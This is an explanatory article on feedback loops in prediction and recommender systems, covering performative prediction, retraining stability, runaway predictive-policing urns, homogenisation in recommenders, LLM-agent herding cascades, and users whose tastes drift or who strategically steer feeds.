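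3. The two sets of data differ by at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′, and each unit of difference changes the slope by at most β. So the slope on the data from θ is at most εβ times the distance between θ and θ′.

Putting these together gives

distance between G(θ) and G(θ′) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and θ′

If the factor is below one, every round brings any two starting models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then says that all starting models lead to the same stable point. (Where the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range its slope need not be zero, but the inequality still holds.)

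Unlike Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster, the operator doesn't need to know the response in advance, because each deployment reveals the part of it that the next round needs. With a limited number of records, retraining ends up near the stable point. The guarantee for that case requires the sensitivity to be below half the previous limit. It also requires a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, which is far from practical for a recommender with thousands of features.

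Operators also have to choose how often to deploy. Under "greedy" deployment, they release every small update immediately, much as the streaming systems at ByteDance and Kuaishou do. Under "lazy" deployment, they make many updates using data collected under one model before releasing the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that greedy deployment works particularly well when predictions have a weak effect on people. When the effect is stronger, lazy deployment converges faster, using fewer releases but more records.

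### When retraining does not settle

The more confidently a navigation service forecasts that a side road will be clear, the more drivers take it. Suppose that when the forecast is *q*, the chance that the road stays clear is 1.25 − 1.5*q*, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 then comes true, consistent with the 1954 theorem that some forecast must. If the service starts from 0.52, however, the road is clear with probability 0.47. That becomes the next forecast, and further retraining gives 0.545, 0.43, 0.60, 0.35, 0.73 and 0.16. Each error is one and a half times the last and in the opposite direction. The next forecast is 1, so every driver takes the road and it is certain to jam. The service then forecasts 0, so everyone stays away and the road is certain to be clear. From there the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0, with a loss of 1 every time, compared with 0.25 at the stable point.

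The sensitivity here is 1.5, above the limit of 1, but retraining can still succeed. If the service moves its forecast only halfway towards the observed frequency each time, an error of 0.02 becomes −0.005, and the forecasts settle quickly at 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues analyse small updates of this kind, called repeated gradient descent, but their guarantee requires a weaker response than the one on this road.

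Smaller steps don't help if there is no stable point to reach. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and certain to be 1 if it is lower. A hospital could produce this pattern. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that forecast whether a patient will soon return to hospital, where a high forecast leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. If the hospital follows up only patients with a forecast of at least one half, and follow-up always works, then patients who are forecast to return stay out of hospital, and the next model forecasts that similar patients won't return. Those patients get no follow-up, so they return. Repeated retraining therefore produces forecasts of 1, 0, 1, 0, and patients get follow-up care only in every other period.

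Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of their conditions is missing, even when the response is extremely weak. In one counterexample, the loss is linear in a parameter that can range from −1 to 1, so the best fit is at one end of that range. Deploying a positive value makes −1 the best fit and deploying a negative value makes 1 the best fit, so retraining alternates between the two however little the data move.

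This limits how far the theorem applies to large recommenders, because most of them use neural networks, whose losses aren't strongly convex in their parameters. An operator can add a quadratic penalty on large parameter values to restore strong convexity, but the penalty also changes which model counts as the best fit. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most earlier work on convergence to stable points relied on the same kind of sensitivity condition.

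### Learning and steering

The video service has two ways to reduce its loss. It can fit its forecast to what viewers do now, or it can change what they do so that they become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, they split the performative risk as follows:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

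The first term is the new model's loss on current data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data, which steering uses.

With squared loss, if the viewer watches with probability *p*, the average loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows *p*, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Suppose the service is at its stable point and considers some other forecasts:

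| Forecast | Loss if viewers keep watching with probability 0.6 | Probability after viewers respond | Loss after viewers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

On current data 0.6 is the best forecast, so retraining never moves away from it. A forecast of 1 looks much worse on that data, with a loss of 0.40. But once the service promotes the video as heavily as a forecast of 1 implies, viewers watch it 80% of the time and the loss falls to 0.20. This is lower than the loss at 0.6, even though the new forecast overstates how often viewers watch, because the outcome has become less uncertain.

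Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima can't be far apart when the loss is strongly convex and changes gradually with the data, and people respond weakly to predictions. For the video service, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.4, both large for a forecast that can only range from 0 to 1.

A slightly stronger response makes the stable point the worst forecast available. If the viewer watches with probability 0.2 + 0.6*q*, retraining still converges, this time to 0.5, where the loss is 0.25, higher than for any other forecast. Forecasting 1 makes the viewer watch 80% of the time and forecasting 0 makes them watch 20% of the time, but both have a loss of 0.20. An operator who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, though the choice would matter a great deal if the event were a loan default.

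When the model uses features, steering can also exaggerate differences between people. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event is slightly more likely in one of two equally large groups, and the forecasts widen the gap. With one choice of numbers, the stable model forecasts 0.63 for one group and 0.37 for the other, and both forecasts are correct. The optimal model forecasts 0.70 and 0.30, but the true probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35.

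*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same distinction for an oracle, a system whose only output is its predictions. If an oracle chooses the prediction that will score highest, counting the prediction's own effect on the outcome, that prediction may not come true, but if it treats the outcome as fixed while choosing, it ends up at a prediction that does. Retraining as Perdomo and colleagues define it also treats the outcome as fixed, though other training methods may produce models that steer outcomes even if nobody intended it.

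Steering also depends on people continuing to respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and others in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the forecaster. If the viewer stops taking the service's promotion seriously, and the probability of watching becomes 0.3 + 0.2*q*, a forecast of 1 has a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.23 for a truthful forecast of 0.375.

Steering is not always a fault. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe school districts in the United States that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them. The schools want those forecasts to turn out wrong. A district that judged its model only by accuracy would count each student it helped to graduate as an error.

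### What accuracy can guarantee

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returns to the 1928 question with newer methods. He proves that forecasters can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people respond. The proof covers outcomes within fixed limits and assumes that predictions change people's outcomes but not their features.

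"Accurate" here means multicalibrated on the data that the predictions themselves produce. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens 70% of the time when the forecast is 0.7, and similarly for every other forecast. Multicalibration requires this within each of many groups as well, such as young viewers or people who watch late at night. Formally, the forecaster chooses a collection of tests *c*, each a function of a person's features *x* and the forecast *p*, and every one of them must satisfy

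| E[ c(x, p) (y − p) ] | ≤ a small tolerance

If the only test is one that always equals 1, the condition requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo identifies this as the guarantee studied in the 1954 papers. If every possible test were included, each forecast would have to equal the true probability for people with those features. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition also means that no test in a matching collection can distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses weighted by the forecasts.

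The proof does not require behaviour to change continuously with the forecast. It uses existing algorithms that make forecasts one at a time and stay multicalibrated on average, even when an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts can't cause more error than such an adversary. One of these algorithms, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to cases similar to the present one, and looks for a forecast at which this sum is zero. After enough rounds, the final predictor picks one of the earlier rounds at random for each new person and uses the rule from that round. The calibration error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times as many records make it about ten times smaller.

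The random choice is essential. Perdomo gives an example in which the probability of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single forecast equals the resulting probability. But a forecaster who picks at random, with equal chances, between 0.5 and a number slightly above it is right on average. A test that separated the two forecasts exactly would detect the error of 0.01, but tests that change continuously with the forecast can't detect it once the two are close enough.

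These forecasts pass all the continuous tests but are nearly useless. The event happens about half the time, the forecast is always about one half, and the squared loss is 0.25, essentially the highest any forecast could produce here. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and always forecasting 1 would make it happen 99% of the time, so either would reduce the loss to 0.01.

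The example shows that calibration can't rule out bad results, not that it usually leads to them. Perdomo also proves that for yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, multicalibration against a suitable set of tests implies stability, meaning that no alternative in the comparison class does better on the data that the forecasts produce. So the guarantee resolves Morgenstern's doubt about whether published forecasts can be right, but it doesn't establish which of the futures that a forecast can bring about is worth having.

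### Slow responses, several models and unknown maps

The distribution map describes where people's behaviour ends up but leaves out how long they take to get there. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of new route advice, while loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a new scoring model. Brown and others therefore replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution based on the model and the present distribution. A model and a distribution form a stable pair when people have stopped adapting and the model is the best fit to what they do.

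A loop can become stable when people adapt slowly. If drivers complete only half of their adjustment each time the navigation service retrains, an error of 0.02 in the side-road forecast becomes −0.005, just as it did when the service took half steps.

Gradual adjustment can also hide the benefit of steering. Suppose viewers of the chair video make half of their remaining adjustment each week, and the service switches its forecast from 0.6 to 1. The probability of watching rises to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.775 over the first three weeks, and the loss is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.225. The loss under the old forecast was 0.24, so anyone who judged the new one within two weeks would reject it. Brown and others proposed intermediate models to use until people settle, but these require a good mathematical model of how people adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for cases where the operator has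 to learn from real deployments and people take years to adapt.

Other companies' models can also affect the same people. Suppose three navigation services each advise a third of the drivers near the side road, and each moves the probability of a clear road by 0.5 for a unit change in its forecast. If one service retrains while the others keep their forecasts fixed, it converges, because 0.5 is below the limit. If all three retrain together on the same traffic data, their combined response is 1.5, which is above the limit, and their forecasts swing between 0 and 1. None of the three could discover this by testing only its own effect. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Narang and others that competing decision-makers who retrain simultaneously do converge if the loss meets certain conditions.

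Bertrand and others studied generative models trained partly on their own output. They found that retraining converges if generated data make up a small enough share of the training set.

The operator seldom knows the distribution map. Simple retraining doesn't require it, but finding an optimum requires information about models the operator hasn't deployed. If the video service knew that the response was a straight line, it could work out the whole response from two rounds of retraining. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4 lead to probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, from which the service could calculate the 0.3 and the 0.5 in the formula. Without that knowledge, it would learn little about the effect of a forecast of 1, because retraining from 0.2 never produces a forecast above 0.6.

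One way to learn more is to vary the model slightly and follow the direction in which the performative risk falls. This finds the optimum reliably only if the risk has a single low point, and a strong response can break that condition even when the loss itself is bowl-shaped. With the response 0.2 + 0.6*q*, small steps that lower the risk lead to 1 if they start just above the stable point and to 0 if they start just below it. Methods that search more widely borrow from bandit problems, in which a gambler must try several slot machines to find the best. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model's operator has an advantage over the gambler, because each deployment reveals a whole distribution of data and not just one score. The operator can use those data to calculate how any other model would do on them, which leaves only the shift in people's behaviour uncertain.

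Researchers have to measure that shift in experiments on people or assume it. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. Such a dataset would cover only models that somebody had deployed, and collecting it could be very expensive or unethical. Researchers invent the response instead. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula to decide how applicants changed their features to get a better score. Simulations like this can check whether an algorithm behaves according to the theorem, but not whether real borrowers, viewers or drivers respond weakly enough for the theorem to apply.

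## How choices made on advice become biased records

When people respond to a prediction, they change the data for the next model. But a feedback loop can also amplify itself when the tastes and habits of the people in the data stay fixed. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a video service learns whether a viewer likes a clip only if the viewer comes across it. This is called selective observation. The record contains outcomes only for options that the system's advice led someone to try, so it depends on that advice.

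### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing programs use past incidents to decide where to send patrols. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. At first they count only discovered incidents, those the officer comes across on patrol.

An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds an incident there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues generously assume that the officer finds incidents at each district's true crime rate,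 which never changes, so the program influences only the officer's behaviour.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols. Instead, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the share stays close to 62%, and more patrolling does not correct the old imbalance.

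If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols tends to 100%. To see why, call the crime rates λA and λB and the numbers of balls nA and nB. The chance that the next new ball is red is

nA λA / (nA λA + nB λB)

whereas A's true share of the crime is λA / (λA + λB). The first formula multiplies each crime rate by the number of balls already in the urn, so a district with a longer record gets more new records from the same amount of crime.

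Suppose districts A and B each have ten incidents on record, and the police make 100 patrols a month. A patrol finds an incident 30% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, so A has 60% of the crime. The table gives average results, and its last column shows them after a correction explained below.

| Month | Patrols to A | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | Patrols to A with the correction |
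|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 57.1 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 17.7 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 18.5 | 7.7 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 63.5 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 59.3 |

After the first month, the record shows 25 incidents in A and 20 in B, so A gets 55.6 of the next 100 patrols. With this shift, patrols find more incidents in A than before and fewer in B. A's share passes the correct 60% in the fourth month and keeps rising, to 71% after a year and about 85% after ten years.

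The proof describes the eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to arrive. Ensign and colleagues give an example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the second eventually gets every patrol. Leaving chance aside, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need roughly 350 billion records before that district got 90% of the patrols. Deleting old records makes the process much faster, because the early balance no longer slows the shift. If a record lasts half a year on average, the district reaches 90% after about twelve years. A program that trains only on recent data is therefore more exposed to this effect than the basic urn.

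### Correcting for where the officer went

Police can correct the records by discounting each incident they find by the chance that a patrol was there to find it. If 90% of patrols go to A, they drop nine in ten of the incidents found there. In B, which gets 10% of patrols, they drop one in ten. They could also keep every incident and divide its count by the chance of a patrol. Survey statisticians use this method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, to correct for some people being more likely than others to be in a sample.

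The last column of the table divides each incident by the area's share of patrols. In the second month, 57.1 patrols in A find 17.1 incidents, and each counts as 1 / 0.571, or 1.75, for a total of 30. The 42.9 patrols in B find 8.6 incidents, and each counts as 2.33, for a total of 20. The record grows by 30 for A and 20 for B every month, however the police split their patrols, so A's share approaches 60%.

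This works less well when a district gets very few patrols. If it gets one patrol in a hundred, each incident recorded there counts as a hundred, so the estimate varies widely. If it gets none, there are no incidents to weight. The weighting also can't correct for what officers do once they arrive. If officers in district A write up offences that officers in district B ignore, the corrected record approaches the ratio of write-ups rather than the ratio of crimes. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if incidents don't track the true crime rate.

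Programs also use incidents that residents report, which enter the record no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, and residents report at the true crime rate, A's share in the example settles at 65% instead of 60%. Reports therefore stop the runaway but leave a moderate error. Discounting only the discovered incidents and adjusting the weight of the reports removes that error too. The assumption that residents report at the true crime rate is favourable, though, since a heavier police presence might change how often they call.

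Ensign and colleagues took more realistic numbers from an earlier simulation of Oakland, California, by Lum and Isaac. The historical data had 609 incidents in the district with the most, 379 in the next and 7 in a district chosen at random. Estimated daily drug-use incidents were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first district had 87 times as many records as the random one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. The researchers compared the first district with each of the others in an urn where every ball had a 1% chance of vanishing each day. When the urn was updated with discovered incidents alone, the simulations ended up sending every patrol to the first district. Its correct share of patrols was 56.7% against the second district and 61.0% against the random one, and the corrected urn appeared to approach these shares.

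The same discount helped PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. In one-year simulations, the program retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The share of patrols sent to each area varied wildly from run to run. Once the researchers filtered the incidents this way, the shares varied around the correct values, though still with considerable noise. A police force could apply such a filter without access to the program's internal workings. However, the simulations do not show what happened in any city, and their "true" drug use is an estimate.

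### Recommenders trained on their own results

A viewer can ignore a recommendation, unlike the patrol officer in the model, who always follows the program's directions. But a clip ranked hundredth will get few views however good it is. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early demonstration of how this affects a recommender that trains on the resulting data. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, they simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed.

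In each round, every user picks one new item. The user scores each item by multiplying its expected appeal by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is its position in the recommended list, and picks the item with the highest score. An item in tenth place must therefore look 6.3 times as appealing as the item in first place to compete with it. On average, users already know 98% of an item's value to them, so a recommender can help by putting a good item near the top but gives them little new information. The results depend on this choice rule, although Chaney and colleagues found that they held for other position weights.

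The researchers trained each recommender in two ways. One version trained once, after 50 rounds, and stayed the same for another 50. The other trained after every round from the tenth onwards. To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. Two users who had each picked 50 items, 20 of them in common, would score 20 / 80, or 0.25. The researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, because people with similar tastes should pick some of the same items anyway.

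After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, every recommender except a random one made users more alike than ideal choices required. This excess similarity kept growing with further rounds, without a matching gain in how much users benefited from their choices. Users picked items near the top of the list partly because of their position, and the next round of training treated those picks as evidence of taste.

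Users whose choices fell furthest short of the ideal generally made choices that overlapped most with those of their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues interpret this as harm from homogenisation. Another possible explanation is that the models represented unusual tastes badly, which would make recommendations less valuable to users with those tastes and push them towards other people's items. In a preliminary test, the researchers reweighted the training data to account for the recommendations that had influenced it, on the same principle as the urn's discount. This could make users both less alike and better served by their choices.

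### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

An app's recommendations can increase the variety of each person's choices while reducing variety across the group. Suppose ten people each have a different regular café and visit it ten times. An app then sends all of them to the same five of those cafés, twice each. Each person now visits five cafés instead of one, but the other five cafés have no customers.

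In *The urban impact of AI*, Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) found this pattern in a simulation based on check-ins by 1,083 people in New York on Foursquare, a service where users record the places they visit. They trained several recommenders on the first 210 days of data and simulated the remaining 94, retraining the recommenders weekly. The real data determined what kind of place a person wanted next, such as a restaurant. The simulated person chose from a recommended list with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the person returned to a familiar place or explored a new one, according to a standard model of human movement.

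The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every venue gets the same number of visits and approaches 1 as visits concentrate on a few. When everyone used a neural-network recommender called MultiVAE, the average person's coefficient was 0.09, compared with about 0.2 when no one did, so people spread their visits more evenly. But the coefficient for all visits together rose by 47%, to 0.70, because people spread their visits over the same popular venues. Results for Tokyo were similar. ItemKNN, an older method that recommends places similar to those a person has already visited, made visits slightly more even both for individuals and overall.

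*The Diversity Paradox revisited* applied a similar design to the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. It compared eight recommenders over 24 simulated months, with monthly retraining for the first year and a sliding window of recent data after that. On Amazon, higher adoption of the recommenders generally made total demand more concentrated. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. On Last.fm, collective demand changed much less, while individual listening became considerably more even.

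| Setting | Recommender | Individual variety as adoption rises | Collective variety as adoption rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York venues | MultiVAE | Large rise | Large fall |
| New York venues | ItemKNN | Small rise | Small rise |
| Amazon purchases | SpectralCF | Little change | Large fall |
| Last.fm listening | ItemKNN | Large rise | Rise |

A person's consumption can become more even without their discovering anything new. The individual coefficient in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* counts only items that the person has consumed, so someone who divides their listening equally between two artists scores 0, as does someone who divides it equally among twenty. With SpectralCF on Last.fm, people mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already played.

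At the end of the simulation, people with higher adoption rates had more varied consumption, but within each run, individual variety fell month after month. The paper concludes that the apparent contradiction between individual and collective variety comes largely from comparing adoption rates at a single moment.

It is less clear how much of the decline the recommenders caused, because it occurred at every adoption rate tested, including zero. The rule for unaided choices could produce a decline by itself. It draws 40% of the options from what the person has chosen most and another 40% from what everyone has chosen most, so past choices reinforce themselves. The measure may contribute too. Someone who buys coffee nine times in ten and tea otherwise has a coefficient of 0 after buying one of each and 0.4 after 90 coffees and 10 teas, although the habit hasn't changed.

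In both 2026 simulations, a simulated person who accepts advice picks from the list according to the recommender's own scores, with no further check against personal taste. At full adoption, every new record is therefore a sample of the recommender's output. In the New York simulation, the choice rule also doesn't make crowded restaurants less attractive, though queues would send some real diners elsewhere. The main comparisons in both simulations vary adoption while retraining continues, so they don't separate the direct effect of advice from the effect of retraining on the resulting choices. Chaney and colleagues separated these effects by comparing a single training with repeated training.

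Evidence from real users would help but is hard to obtain. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies and noted that large companies own most of the relevant data and seldom share it. In some of the experiments with real users reviewed in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, recommendations broadened individual choices but concentrated total demand. In others, they narrowed individual choices as well.

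### Herding on a visible count

Selective observation can also distort a record that isn't used to train a model. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Where people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the songs' success was more unequal and less predictable. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for language-model agents.

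Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, selected four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn. Agents could recommend only the songs they had selected, so the count reflected attention as well as merit.

The researchers tested 13 models, each in 17 separate "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, which gave a baseline for each song's appeal. In eight worlds with weak influence, 720 agents saw the counts beside titles listed in random order. The other eight worlds had strong influence, with the most recommended titles at the top.

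One measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, *p*, with its share in the baseline, *q*:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

The first measure is 0 if the shares are identical. If songs with half the market doubled their shares and the rest got nothing, it would be log 2, or about 0.69. The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run under the same conditions. The researchers also checked for self-correction by testing whether recommendations matched the baseline ranking better in the second half of a run than in the first.

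Counts moved every model's recommendations away from its baseline. The average divergence was about nine times that of the Music Lab participants under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that reason before answering diverged less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence. Unpredictability also rose in every model. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, was an extreme case, since under strong influence the choices of its first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with those of all later agents, while the baseline shares correlated at only 0.118 with the final ones.

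When agents could select 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. This suggests that the limit on what agents examined partly caused both. Popularity may also have affected how agents judged the lyrics, because the counts were visible at that stage too.

The experiment is better evidence about groups of language models than about people. The human data came from Music Lab, where participants listened to recordings, downloaded songs and chose how many to sample. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as qualitative and call for a matched experiment with people. Music Lab participants were also much more likely than most of the models to pick from the top of a list, so position may explain some of the participants' apparent herding under strong influence.

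People and models differed more clearly in self-correction. The Music Lab participants' later choices moved closer to the baseline ranking in 15 of 16 influenced worlds, while the models' changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence. Researchers who used such agents as stand-ins for a platform's users would probably overestimate how long a lucky early lead lasts. The error may shrink with newer models, since those with higher scores on a general capability index diverged less, but models that diverged less did not always self-correct.

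## How people's tastes, beliefs and reliance change

In the patrol and shopping simulations, the records went wrong even though tastes and habits stayed fixed. Real people's tastes and habits may also change. Suppose a woman watches far more chair-repair clips in June than in January. She may have come to enjoy them, or to believe that mending a chair costs less than replacing it. Her reliance, meaning the share of her behaviour that follows the system's advice, may have grown, so that she lets the next clip play instead of choosing one. Or she may let clips run to the end because she thinks the service will then send her more like them.

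The log records the same effective views in all four cases, but her behavior would differ if the service stopped recommending the clips. If she had acquired a new taste or belief, she might search for them. If she had only been relying on the feed, she would watch whatever replaced them. If she had been steering the service, she would probably try another signal.

### Interests that grow with exposure

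Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a viewer's interest in an item as a number μ, which is positive for liking and negative for disliking. In their simulations, the chance of a click is 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. A click raises μ by a small amount, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount.

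Suppose the step is 0.01 and the viewer starts at an interest of 1. She clicks more often than not, so her interest rises at first by an average of 0.0046 per showing. Ignoring random variation, she clicks 83% of the time after 100 showings, 91% after 200 and over 99% after 500. A viewer who starts at −1 loses interest at the same rate. If a viewer starts at 0, the first few clicks largely decide whether her interest rises or falls.

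Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if its distance from the starting value has no limit. They prove two versions of this:

- In weak degeneracy, interest passes any given limit at some time, though it may come back. This requires a level of interest at and above which the next step always has some chance of going up, and at and below which it always has some chance of going down (plus a technical continuity condition).
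- In strong degeneracy, interest goes off to plus or minus infinity and stays away. For this, each step must also have a maximum size. The average step must be upwards by more than some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downwards by more than some fixed amount once it is low enough.

The weak condition tells us little, because even a viewer who gets bored meets it. If each click lowers her interest in an item by 0.01 and each showing without a click raises it, her interest keeps returning towards 0. A long enough run of unlikely steps would still carry it past any limit, but the wait would be astronomically long. The strong condition is the one with practical consequences, and it assumes that boredom never becomes the stronger effect, however often the viewer has seen the item. In the simulations, the researchers drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and stated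 that interest runs away for every item. That can't be right for items with a negative step, which behave like the bored viewer.

The proofs concern a single item shown repeatedly, so the runaway comes from the viewer. The recommender affects only which interests run away and how fast. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders that each showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a system that knew which items most reinforced the viewer's interest in them, followed by one that knew her current interests exactly and showed her favourites. They moved more slowly under two standard learning methods that sometimes try uncertain items, and slowest under random selection, though even then they drifted. Better predictions therefore made the drift faster. Exploration doesn't reliably slow it, since trying more items can reveal the ones that reinforce interest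 most.

The proposed remedy is to show each item only a limited number of times, which requires the supply of new items to grow at least in proportion to time. That is easy if an item is a clip. But the model also allows an item to be a whole category, and it is much harder for a service to find another subject as absorbing as chairs than another clip about chairs.

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) assume that people's tastes move towards whatever is recommended, whether or not they click on it, while the recommender treats those tastes as fixed. Under some conditions the recommender still learns what people like, but recommenders that explore less can polarise tastes. The paper also reviews an earlier model by Kalimeris and others, in which engagement rises as tastes become less diverse.

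People can also use a service more without liking it more. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users whose choices combine habit with planning. Under a recommender that maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up overusing the service, while those who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Like the results of the taste models, these depend on an assumption about how people behave that still needs testing on real people.

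### Users who hold back

All these models leave out viewers who notice the drift and respond to it. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) represent a person's opinion as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). After a click, the next opinion is a weighted average of the person's original opinion, their current opinion and the recommended content. Without a click, the average excludes the content, and the other two weights increase to make up the difference.

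Suppose a person's new opinion puts a weight of 0.3 on her original opinion, 0.2 on her current one and 0.5 on the content she sees. She starts firmly against, at −1, and keeps getting content at 1. If she clicks every time, her opinion moves to 0, then 0.2, then 0.24, and settles at 0.25, which is slightly in favour. If she then stops clicking, the weights become 0.6 on her original opinion and 0.4 on her current one, and her opinion moves to −0.5, −0.8 and −0.92 as it returns to −1.

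The paper compares three policies for clicking on content. Someone who always clicks ends up with a fixed mixture of her original opinion and the content. Someone who keeps reducing her clicks by a constant factor eventually stops clicking, and her opinion returns to where it began. Someone who cuts back only when her opinion drifts beyond some tolerance ends up within that tolerance of her original opinion, and may still be able to click sometimes.

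These people recover because the model assumes that, without clicks, something outside the platform always draws them back and their original opinion carries at least as much weight as their current one. The model of Jiang and colleagues has no such pull, so a viewer who stopped seeing an item would keep whatever interest she had in it. The third policy also requires a person to remember what she used to think, which is hard if the change felt like learning something. The proofs hold the recommended content constant, so they describe how a person resists a fixed influence. Only the paper's numerical experiments let the platform change its recommendations in response.

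### Users who steer

Some users hold back, which protects their own opinions, while others change their behaviour to change the recommender. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive users, who respond to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable now, from strategic users, who also consider how their response will affect later recommendations. For example, a strategic user who likes a cat video but doesn't want a feed full of cats may scroll past it.

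To test for this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Everyone had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest neither. The player chose songs at random throughout, so any difference between groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

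People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered. Promising people personal recommendations increased likes and dislikes by 3.6 per session and quick skips by 3.0. Nearly half the participants said they steer recommenders in daily life, for example by using private browsing or keeping separate accounts for different moods.

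Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues respond that the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on other controls, which no instructions had mentioned. This is stronger evidence for an effect of the promise than for an effect of the information. If people used the like button more in order to improve later recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, but the study found no significant difference of this kind. The researchers suggest that people bring habits from services such as Spotify. Some may also simply have used the button the instructions had mentioned.

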